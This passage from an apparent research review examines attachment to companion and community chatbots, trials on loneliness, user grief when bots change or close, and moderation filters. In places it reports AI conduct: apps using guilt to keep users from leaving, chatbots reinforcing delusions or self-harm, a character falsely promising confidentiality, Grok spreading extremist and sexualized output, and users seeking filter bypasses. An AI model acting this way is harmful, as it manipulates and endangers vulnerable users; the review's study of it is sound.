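Ye and colleagues' results suggest that unpredictability may contribute to both risks. An operator cannot specify what an LLM bot will say, and this is part of what makes the bot fun. Nine in ten fans said that unpredictability had helped attract them, and more than 90% found Neuro-sama more unpredictable than human VTubers. One interviewee enjoyed seeing the character get around its filters. The field experiments are consistent with this, as BabyBot's members liked sentences that almost made sense, and some of Catherine's regulars disliked her fixed replies. If this is right, making a bot safer by making it predictable will also make it less lovable, and an operator who wants a popular bot has a reason to tolerate some bad output.

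Ye and colleagues conclude that Neuro-sama's fans come for its unpredictability and stay for its consistent character. In their survey, 83% of respondents saw a coherent and distinctive personality in its behavior. Some interviewees valued the absence of a human performer, because a human can stop playing the role or quit, while the AI "never breaks character". Fans seem to want surprises that fit the character. Most operators and fans would not want a surprise such as a remark denying the Holocaust.

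Unpredictable content and attachment also occur without each other. Nguyen and colleagues note that companion chatbots before LLMs were scripted and predictable, yet people formed emotional ties with chatbots even then. A feature such as Reddit Answers can give bad advice without users growing fond of it.

Responsiveness is a better candidate for a shared cause. An LLM can reply to anything, in whatever tone the conversation takes. This lets a companion chatbot match a lonely user's mood, and it also let Grok echo extremist posts. The operator can't predict what people will say, so a bot that adapts closely to them will sometimes say things the operator never intended.

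The distinction matters because the two explanations predict different results as models improve. If unpredictability caused attachment, more reliable bots would attract less of it. But Ye and colleagues warn that consistency and reliability can intensify emotional bonds, even when fans fully understand that the character is artificial. A bot that stays in character, remembers its regulars and never says anything hateful would be much easier to control than Neuro-sama was in 2022, but people would probably become more attached to it.

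## Evidence on emotional dependence and its effects

It is hard to establish how chatbots affect their users. If a chatbot's heaviest users are lonely, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have sought it out because they already were. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning participants to groups at random, so that on average the groups differ only in what the researchers gave them.

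Five trials from 2025 and 2026 tested the effects of chatbot use. Fang and colleagues varied how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how warmly a chatbot behaved. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games, and *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a fellow student. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI.

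| Trial | People | Length | What chance decided | Result for loneliness or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Four weeks | Text or voice, and the kind of topic | Small differences between conditions |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 | Four weeks | How warm the chatbot was, and one session or many | No discernible benefit |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Three weeks | Replika or word games | No overall difference |
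| Li and colleagues | 296 | Two weeks | A chatbot, a fellow student or a journal | Less loneliness only with the student |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | Two weeks | Fourteen days without AI assistants, or one | Slightly less loneliness after fourteen days |

All five studied private use, as does nearly all the other research on dependence.

### Assigned use and chosen use

Fang and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, socializing with real people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5.

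The assigned conditions made little difference. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that voice users ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. The largest of these effects was on emotional dependence (a coefficient of −0.11). People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03) but slightly less dependent (−0.06), which does not fit well with the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

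A more worrying result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Although the trial was randomized, this result is a correlation, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. Their averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. A quarrel with a friend in the second week, for example, might have made someone both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

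Adjusting for time spent also weakens the comparison between voice and text. People assigned to voice talked for about six minutes a day, against 4.35 for those assigned to text, so the adjustment matches ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users. The comparison is then no longer between randomly assigned groups, and it may make voice look better than it is.

Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month in all conditions. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Most participants also started with little dependence (the average was 1.45 on the five-point scale after the first week), so the trial is more informative about ordinary users than about those most at risk.

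### Effects of a warmer chatbot

Kirk and colleagues changed the chatbot itself using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. The vector made Llama-3.1-70B more "relationship-seeking", with more humor, simulated emotion, talk about itself and interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of the vector, they produced five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. One group of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, and another group of 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

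On scales from 0 to 100, people given the warm versions scored about 6 points higher for sadness when conversations ended than people given the cold ones, and 10 points higher for feeling understood. The moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. Because people were assigned versions at random, these results show much more strongly than any survey that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become. Operators of community bots choose that manner when they write a bot's character description.

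The appeal of warmth faded over four weeks, while sadness at parting rose. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between "liking" and "wanting", in which people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. They acknowledge that novelty also fades in healthy relationships while attachment deepens. But they are concerned because people also came to feel less understood, and the four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

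This interpretation is plausible, but sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People may be a little sad at the end of anything they have done every day for a month, even if it doesn't involve a chatbot.

A six-point difference in reported sadness also falls far short of dependence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that the bonds in these studies could be meaningful to people, but that the evidence did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

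The effect of topic differed between the two largest trials. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned emotional conversations relied on the chatbot nearly 9 points more than people assigned political ones, whereas Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence with personal topics. The two teams measured different things. Kirk and colleagues counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance, and a debate about government policy offers little advice to act on. Fang and colleagues asked about needing the chatbot and being distressed without it.

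Some companies design for longer use more directly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), an annotated review, describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which answered a user's goodbye with tactics such as guilt or suggesting that the user would miss something. These tactics increased engagement in a sample of the general population. This shows that an operator can influence when people leave, although more engagement is not the same as dependence.

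### A chatbot compared with other activities and other people

In a trial by Guingrich and Graziano, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or, as a control, playing word games on a phone or computer. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. This is good evidence against the idea that nearly everyone who tries a companion app becomes dependent on it. It is weaker evidence that the apps have no effect, because a trial of 183 people could easily miss a small one.

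Guingrich and Graziano found that people in the chatbot group who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. They consider this pattern a possible cause for concern. But the scale measured how far an answer was from neutral in either direction, so someone who thought Replika had greatly improved her friendships scored the same as someone who thought it had ruined them. The study also did not randomly assign how humanlike people found the chatbot, so this result is another correlation.

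Li and colleagues randomly assigned first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although the team had designed it as an ideal friend.

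Fortune (2026) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley, who argues that a chatbot cannot give people the sense of being known by another person. Kirk and colleagues' results only partly support him, since their participants felt better understood by a warm chatbot than by a cold one, though less so as the weeks passed. Part of the difference in Li and colleagues' trial may simply be because the students had all just arrived at university and a fellow student could become a real friend.

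For a community bot, comparison with the fellow student is more useful than comparison with the journal, because members of a Discord server already have other people to talk to. The bot may be worse for them than the conversation it replaces, even if it is better than nothing.

Some studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* describes one study in which loneliness fell after a short period of using a social chatbot, and social anxiety fell later. It also describes a paper reporting several studies in which loneliness fell, apparently in part because people felt heard. According to the review, the first study is weaker evidence than a well-controlled randomized trial, and running several studies does not by itself establish a cause. These findings may also be compatible with Li and colleagues'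 result, since a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely two weeks later.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Trials that give people a chatbot reveal little about those who have used one for years. Zhao and colleagues therefore recruited people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether anyone had used their ChatGPT account on another device.

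Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

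The participants were not especially attached to ChatGPT. More than 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant can reduce human contact simply by answering questions people would otherwise have asked each other. Participants described this in 7.7% of written answers, saying they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for something they would normally have got from AI. But in 42.3% of answers, they reported little or no change in their social lives.

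If this explanation is right, a helpful bot that nobody is attached to could also weaken a community. The developers' bot that answers questions about PETSc might do so as easily as Catherine, because other members don't have to answer the questions it handles. However, the trial measured in-person contact, and asking a stranger for help on Discord may matter less to people than asking a friend for a recipe.

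There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and those offered $80 to avoid AI may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. About 26% of the one-day group did not finish, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and the statistical correction for this relies on assumptions about the people who left. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations. The effect on loneliness was a third of that size, with a p-value of 0.03, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

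People who used a chatbot more each day did not benefit measurably more from stopping, although people who had had their accounts longer did. The result for daily use counts against the simplest explanation of Fang and colleagues' correlation between time and loneliness, which is that time with a chatbot makes people lonely. If it did, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping.

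### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for longer than any of these trials but did not assign them to different conditions. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it.

Participants who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to be using them later, and they tended to use them more for companionship and disclose more about themselves. This held even after the researchers accounted for how much companionship people had sought at first, which suggests that frequent use can become personal over time. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots as involving companionship rose from 173 to 217.

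Heavier use at the start predicted lower well-being a year later only indirectly, through continued use, and this association was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Heavy users at the second survey also spent less time with others in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between use and lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues take this as support for social displacement, the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it had fallen. People who had lost touch with friends for some other reason and then turned to Character.AI would produce the same pattern. More frequent surveys would help show whether the chatbot use or the loss of contact came first.

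Dropout is a further problem, because nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and had used the chatbots less intensively than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences where they could, but no correction can account for users who dropped out for reasons the first survey did not cover.

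### What people post on Reddit

Studies of Reddit posts give a more vivid picture of dependence but less evidence of how common it is. According to Scientific American, Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues examined nearly 600 posts about Replika and mental health from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that they found signs of emotional dependence and identified features that might encourage it, including Replika's frequent messages expressing intense needs of its own. This early study is now mainly of historical interest, though it helped later researchers decide what to look for. It could not show what share of Replika's users were dependent, because people with nothing to report had little reason to post.

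Chu and colleagues' collection of shared chats, cited earlier as evidence of emotional mirroring, is much larger but has similar limits. Half of the exchanges contained five turns or fewer, so a reader usually sees one striking moment without the months around it. Much of the content was also small talk.

Chu and colleagues describe the users as often young, male and prone to unhealthy ways of coping, but they inferred coping from the forums that users had in common, without assessing any individual. They defined one end of their coping scale partly by a forum for people actively struggling with alcohol and the other partly by a forum for people in recovery. Forums about AI companions fell nearer the first end, and about 41% of their links to other forums led to mental health communities. This is useful evidence that people who discuss companion apps also tend to visit forums where people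 discuss distress. It does not show whether the apps caused that distress, and the description of users may be wrong for any particular member.

For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from the forums r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. They used LLMs to help sort the posts into themes and reported that the largest theme, difficulties with self-control, accounted for 38.6% of them. One person described exchanging almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot, and others described relapsing after trying to stop.

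The 38.6% figure is much less informative than the accounts. One of the two forums exists for people who consider themselves addicted to chatbots, so addiction was bound to be a common subject. The group also includes posts offering advice and support for recovery. The percentage is a share of only 1,185 posts, the total of the counts in the table of themes, which is fewer than half of the collection. Zhu and colleagues warn that forum posts may overrepresent extreme experiences and that their analysis does not establish how common the problem is or what causes it.

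Surveys can reach people who never post, but the results depend on the questionnaire and on how well respondents know themselves. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. A figure that high mostly suggests that the questionnaire's threshold for "light" dependence was low.

### Rare and severe harm

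The small average effects in the trials do not rule out severe harm to a few people. If one user in 10,000 came to serious harm within a month, a trial the size of Fang and colleagues' would have only about a 9% chance of including one such person. Companion use is also common enough for rare harms to matter. A third of the UK adults in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily.

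Evidence on severe cases therefore has to come from other sources. Chung et al. (2026) studied news reports of psychiatric harm associated with generative AI and found that they concentrated on the worst outcomes, particularly suicides of young people. The reports repeatedly described very intensive use and existing vulnerability. Journalists have more reason to cover a death than a user who is fine, and the researchers say that such reports cannot establish a cause.

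Medical records are a better source than news stories because clinicians don't choose cases for their news value. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes an analysis of thousands of patients' records that found cases where chatbots appeared to have reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or made an eating disorder worse. These findings make the news stories harder to dismiss as invented or exaggerated. But clinicians may be more likely to note a patient's chatbot use when it seems to have caused harm, so the records cannot give a reliable rate of harm or show how many patients chatbots helped.

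An October 2026 article on the technology site Futurism makes a stronger claim in its headline, which says that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms". The text of the article, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026), is more careful and says that researchers have linked extensive use to addiction-like attachment, worse psychiatric symptoms and self-harm. The underlying paper, published in *JMIR Mental Health* by a team from Northeastern University London and King's College London, draws on existing research and also mentions short-term reductions in loneliness. It brings scattered warnings together, but the correlations and case reports it relies on cannot prove that chatbots cause these harms.

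*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider literature, describes the evidence more accurately. It reports that dependency-like use and the displacement of human contact have been documented in some groups of users, but that nobody has yet measured how much of either is caused by chatbots in the population as a whole.

### From private chats to groups

One condition for applying these findings to a bot in a group is that members talk to it enough. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial spent an average of just over five minutes a day alone with the chatbot for four weeks. Most people who talked to David sent him ten messages or fewer, and a typical viewer of Neuro-sama gets almost no replies. The trials are a better guide to the few regulars who talk to a community bot every day than to most members.

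For these findings to apply, members would also have to talk to the bot about the kinds of things study participants did. Emotional conversations increased reliance in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and they are probably rarer in a public channel than in private messages. A member who messages the bot privately is much like a Replika user, so the research applies with little adjustment.

The effect of warmth may carry over to groups more easily. Members of a group read the same kind of friendly replies as a person in a private chat, though some are addressed to somebody else. Watching a bot be kind to another member could make people more attached to it, since several of Catherine's regulars formed their impression of her by watching her talk to others, but whether it does is unknown.

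Displacement is the hardest finding to apply to online communities, because people may spend time with a community bot and with each other at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing companions that join conversations among friends or relatives, in the hope of supporting those relationships. Bots raised the number of messages in Meng and colleagues' group chats, but more messages do not necessarily mean that people talk more to each other. If members start answering the bot instead of one another, their friendships could weaken even as the chat gets busier.

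Another difference is that the trials recruited adults or university students, most of whom were paid to take part, whereas most weekly users of Meng and colleagues' system were minors. We can't tell from these trials whether teenagers would be more vulnerable to dependence than the participants or would tire of a bot sooner.

A direct test would randomly assign whole servers to have a bot or not, since everyone on a server can see the bot once a moderator adds it. Researchers would need to measure loneliness and how much members talk to each other, including members who never address the bot. They would also need dozens of servers, because a single quarrel or a popular new game can change the mood of any one server.

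## What happens to attached users when a chatbot changes or closes

People who are attached to a chatbot can lose it without choosing to. The operator can replace the model, rewrite the prompt or tighten a filter overnight while keeping the character's name and picture. If the operator switched Moss, the gardening server's bot, to a new model, it might give better advice about slugs, but a member who chatted with it every evening might feel that somebody else was answering.

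### Why losing a bot is not like losing an app

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study in which Replika users predicted how they would feel about losing their AI companion, a pet, or another favorite such as an app, a car or a game character. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed about losing the companion than the other things, but they expected to mourn it more than anything except the pet. Because these were predictions, they are better evidence of how users regard the companion than of how they would react to losing it.

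*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that an update can feel like a loss when it disrupts, all at once, several of the distinctive features by which users recognize a character. Users may then be unable to fit the new behavior into their picture of the character, and so conclude that the original is gone.

Users also disagree about what the companion is. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analyzed about 800 posts from Reddit forums on AI companions. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software, and some said they had moved theirs to another company's service. A few thought the model was the companion, so replacing the model could mean the companion's death to them, even if other users found the change only inconvenient.

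*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 changes that disrupted relationships with AI companions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026.

| What changed | Example | Cases | Made for safety or compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service, character or model disappeared | The companion app Soulmate shut down | 11 | 5 |
| The model behind the character | A new Character.AI model altered how characters behaved | 4 | 1 |
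| A feature | Replika removed erotic role-play | 1 | 1 |
| How much users could say or keep | The app Chai limited visible chat history to 14 days | 7 | 2 |
| What users could talk about | ChatGPT sent sensitive conversations to a different model | 5 | 5 |
| The means of access | SpicyChat's iPhone app disappeared | 2 | 1 |

Platforms gave adequate warning in only 10 of the 30 cases, and practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in only eight. The collection can't show how often updates upset people, because a change that left the companion accessible counted only if users had visibly reacted badly.

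### Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without announcing it first. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the change also affected adults in other countries. Some of them took the bot's sudden refusals as rejection by a partner. Users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". The next month, Replika restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

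OpenAI, by contrast, announced GPT-5 in advance. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o, whose warmth many users liked, with the new model, which was reportedly colder and less flattering. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it for good in February 2026. Many users still experienced the change as abrupt, according to *Abrupt Termination*, a clinician's newsletter. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the #Keep4o campaign against the model's removal, found that users described the removal as the loss of a unique individual. Some felt betrayed, and one regretted not getting to say goodbye.

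A *Nature Human Behaviour* paper by Julian De Freitas and his colleagues, described in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), compared reactions to the 2023 and 2025 updates. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% of the total in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Of the posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% in the Replika forums and 15% in the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

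The timing makes it likely that the updates caused these shifts, but a forum's mood can also change because different people are posting. The team measured people's language and did not assess anyone's health. The milder reaction to GPT-5 can't show that advance notice helped, because Replika's users had lost a sexual relationship and its forums were already more focused on intimacy. De Freitas worries that attachment to an AI leaves people vulnerable to a company's decisions, though he does not consider the attachment a problem in itself.

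### How large the effects are

Do and colleagues allowed for some of these difficulties. For 19 of their 30 cases, they collected 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the platforms, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to label each post for signs of distress. They also estimated how each forum was already changing, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for other events.

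In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% straight after the change, while the odds rose by 5.8% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal expression. These increases are relative, so if 1% of posts had contained suicidal language before, about 1.1% would afterward. That estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

The increases were larger when a change removed something users relied on to keep the relationship going, such as a model or a permitted kind of conversation. After these changes, the odds of suicidal expression rose 45.6% more, and the odds of loneliness 35.2% more, than after other changes. The odds of loneliness also rose 49.2% more when the platform offered no practical help than when it did. Poor warning made no detectable difference at first, but signs of depression then grew faster.

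These comparisons are rough because there are only 19 cases, and a platform that helps its users may differ from others in many ways. The wording of posts also seems hard to interpret, since grief-related language showed more positive emotion after the changes that did more to break relationships, perhaps because people were posting fond farewells.

After the initial jump, stress declined fast enough to cancel the increase in about two weeks. Users may have adjusted, or the most upset users may have left the forum.

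### The Character.AI bankruptcy

On October 12, 2026, the company behind Character.AI filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that the chief executive, Colin Adams, cited legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits. Families had sued the company over children's suicides and self-harm, and 46 states and territories were investigating it. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. About 12 million people used the app each month, including at least two million children.

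The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would close if nobody made a suitable bid to keep it running. Until then, everything would work as before. The company linked to a page of support resources, reminded users that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and said it intended to warn subscribers before changing paid features. Most platforms in Do and colleagues' collection gave less help. But an exported chat only records what a character said, and for seven weeks users did not know whether they would lose the character itself.

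Disney made the opening bid, offering $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's technology but not for users' chats. The chats were for sale with the rest of the business, and the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarizes their case as California's attorney general presented it. The sale would include chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and the data included risk scores for users the company had flagged. However, the company's privacy policy had said that it did not sell personal information.

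Some characters had themselves promised confidentiality. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" that told a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had obtained its data and built its models. In early November, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the draft contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had requested. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that a later bidder had existed for only a day before its bid, and that its $10 million deal set no privacy limits.

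The company announced the auction's outcome on December 2, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney won its license. The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the buyer would keep the platform running and that chats would move with the platform, so users could keep their characters and histories. The buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

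The sale still needs court approval. The hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sale around December 31. State regulators were still objecting after the auction, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

The dispute is difficult because a chat history is both a confidential record and part of the character's memory. Deleting every history would protect people who never expected a stranger to own their private messages, but attached users would lose a shared past they value. Asking each adult before transferring anything, and deleting the histories of those who don't answer, would serve both groups better. A community bot's records would be harder to divide, because one member may want to keep a conversation that contains messages another wants to erase.

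### When a safety measure breaks the character

The Replika case shows how the two risks can conflict, because a restriction that prevents bad output may also remove what some users love about the bot. In Do and colleagues' collection, all five changes that narrowed what users could talk about were made for safety or compliance, restricted something that supported the relationship, and came without adequate warning. ChatGPT began sending some sensitive conversations to other models, particularly when users were in emotional distress, which is when an attached person may most want the familiar model.

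A stricter filter can also give attached users a reason to get around it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who blamed the platform for a change tended to believe their companion was still intact, or "trapped behind the Safety Layer". They asked other users how to bypass the restrictions. On a Discord server, one member who succeeded could expose everyone else to the output the operator was trying to block.

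However, this conflict does not always arise. Blocking racial slurs leaves most characters unchanged, and a bot that suddenly abuses people is also out of character. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, found that members worried about their companions' personalities drifting even when the model version had not changed. Better control over output could help these users. The conflict is strongest when the operator objects to the relationship itself, as with erotic role-play, or to warmth that encourages dependence.

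### Whether operators should change bots gradually

An operator who gives a bot an appealing character and benefits when people return to it can foresee that some will suffer if it suddenly changes. This is the basis for claiming that operators have a duty to change bots gradually. Reducing the distress may also be inexpensive. *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss without hurting the business in the short term. The reduction was 1.55 standard deviations for people with strong parasocial bonds and 0.81 for those with weaker ones. But the end of an interaction is a much smaller loss than the end of a years-long relationship.

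The experiment also tested warning users, which is different from changing the bot slowly. If *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* is right, users should find a series of small changes easier to adjust to than one large one. But unexplained small changes could make things worse by leaving users constantly unsure whether the character is still the same.

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 fairly gradually. It announced the ban in October 2025, first limited these users to two hours a day, and removed access in late November. Some users still described the ban as "absolute hell". There was no comparison group, so nobody knows whether a sudden ban would have hurt users more.

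The main objection to gradual change is that the delay may harm other people. That objection is decisive for Grok's sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok was posting about 270,000 of them a day, so a week's notice could have meant nearly two million more. The Character.AI ban is a harder case, because the delay left at risk the same children who were losing their companions. Keeping GPT-4o available for a few more months put few outsiders at risk, although a flattering model may harm the people who use it.

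Requiring operators to make every change to a bot gradually is therefore too strict. They should explain each change, say whether it is permanent and offer practical help, all of which they can do without delaying an urgent fix. They should phase in a change only when the delay would not expose anyone to serious harm. They should also keep restrictions narrow. The Italian authority was worried about minors, but Replika's update took the feature away from adults as well. A volunteer who runs a bot on a small server owes members less than a company that sells companionship owes its users, but can still post a short explanation.

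### How forums of users respond together

When Soulmate closed with about a week's notice, its users organized digital funerals. Do and colleagues describe an earlier study of 58 of these users, many of whom spoke of the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found similar attempts after other changes to chatbots. People saved chat logs and personality descriptions to carry a companion's "essence" to a new service, and one said they had partly "reincarnated" a companion on Google's Gemini.

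Attempts to restore a lost companion can keep people from moving on. One user kept loading archived conversations into a chatbot despite knowing that the result was not real, and felt "addicted" to a cycle in which the companion failed and died again. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a change was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it, while those who thought it was final were more likely to reflect on it and move on.

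Users sometimes have good reason to hope that a company will reverse a change. Replika restored erotic role-play to its earlier users, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for a time after users protested. Forum members who encourage each other to accept a loss may therefore be giving up too early, though organizing a campaign may prolong their grief. The research does not show which is better for them, because it analyzed posts and did not follow individual members to see how they fared.

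These forums also mostly bring together people who each lost a private companion, whereas members of a Discord server would lose the same character at the same time. They might take the loss better if they had a say in it, as BabyBot's members did in renaming the bot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who chose to end their relationship with a bot reached closure more easily, though they may already have been more ready to leave.

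## Measures that limit what a community chatbot can say

An operator can limit where a bot talks, which questions it answers and which of its replies reach the channel. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report for the research organization MITRE, reviews 52 chatbot incidents and collects 30 measures against such problems. It compares the measures to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a bad reply gets through only where the holes line up.

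Combining measures works best when they differ. Two filters that each miss one bad reply in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated. But if both look for abusive language, both will miss a polite lie, and so will a third filter of the same kind.

### Limits on channels and topics

Confining a bot to one channel, as the designers of David did, lets other members avoid it and gives moderators less to watch. It doesn't improve the replies, and members can still copy them elsewhere. An operator can also make the bot speak only when somebody tags it, which prevents unprompted replies like those allowed by Meta AI's one-hour rule.

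A topic limit makes the bot decline certain subjects, such as drug doses, or pass them to a person. It suits dangers the operator can predict. Refusals can annoy people, so Stanley and Lettie recommend explaining the refusal and suggesting a next step. This matters a good deal in a support group, because the person refused may be in distress.

The software also has to recognize the topic. *CASS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a bot built for YouBaoBao, a Chinese pregnancy and parenting forum. The researchers wanted it to answer posts that called for sympathy and leave requests for information to people. They sorted 2,300 posts by hand and trained a program on them to tell the two kinds apart. The program was right 86% of the time in tests. If its mistakes fell evenly on both kinds, about one in eight of the posts it passed to the bot would have been a request for information.

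### Word lists and trained classifiers

A word list is cheap and fast, and a volunteer can read and edit it. But it misses misspellings, insinuations and false statements, and it blocks innocent uses of listed words. For example, a list of sexual terms could make a bot useless in a forum about breast cancer.

A classifier learns from labeled examples to score how likely each message is to be harmful. The operator sets a threshold score, and the software blocks any message that reaches it. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

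Because bad replies are rare, most of the replies that even an accurate classifier blocks can be good ones. Suppose a bot writes 10,000 replies, of which 10 are bad, and a classifier catches 95% of the bad replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones. It would block nine or ten bad replies and about 100 good ones. This matters little for a joke bot, but in a support forum each wrongly blocked reply may leave somebody without an answer.

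Platforms seldom publish the figures needed for this calculation. In July 2026 Reddit announced that it had expanded its automatic enforcement against hate and violence to all English text. In the announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), Reddit claimed that the system acts within five seconds of detecting such content, that false positives had fallen by more than 40%, and that enforcement actions had more than tripled. It gave no starting rate for false positives. If the 40% refers to the share of removals that were mistaken, the number of mistaken removals could still have risen by about 80%.

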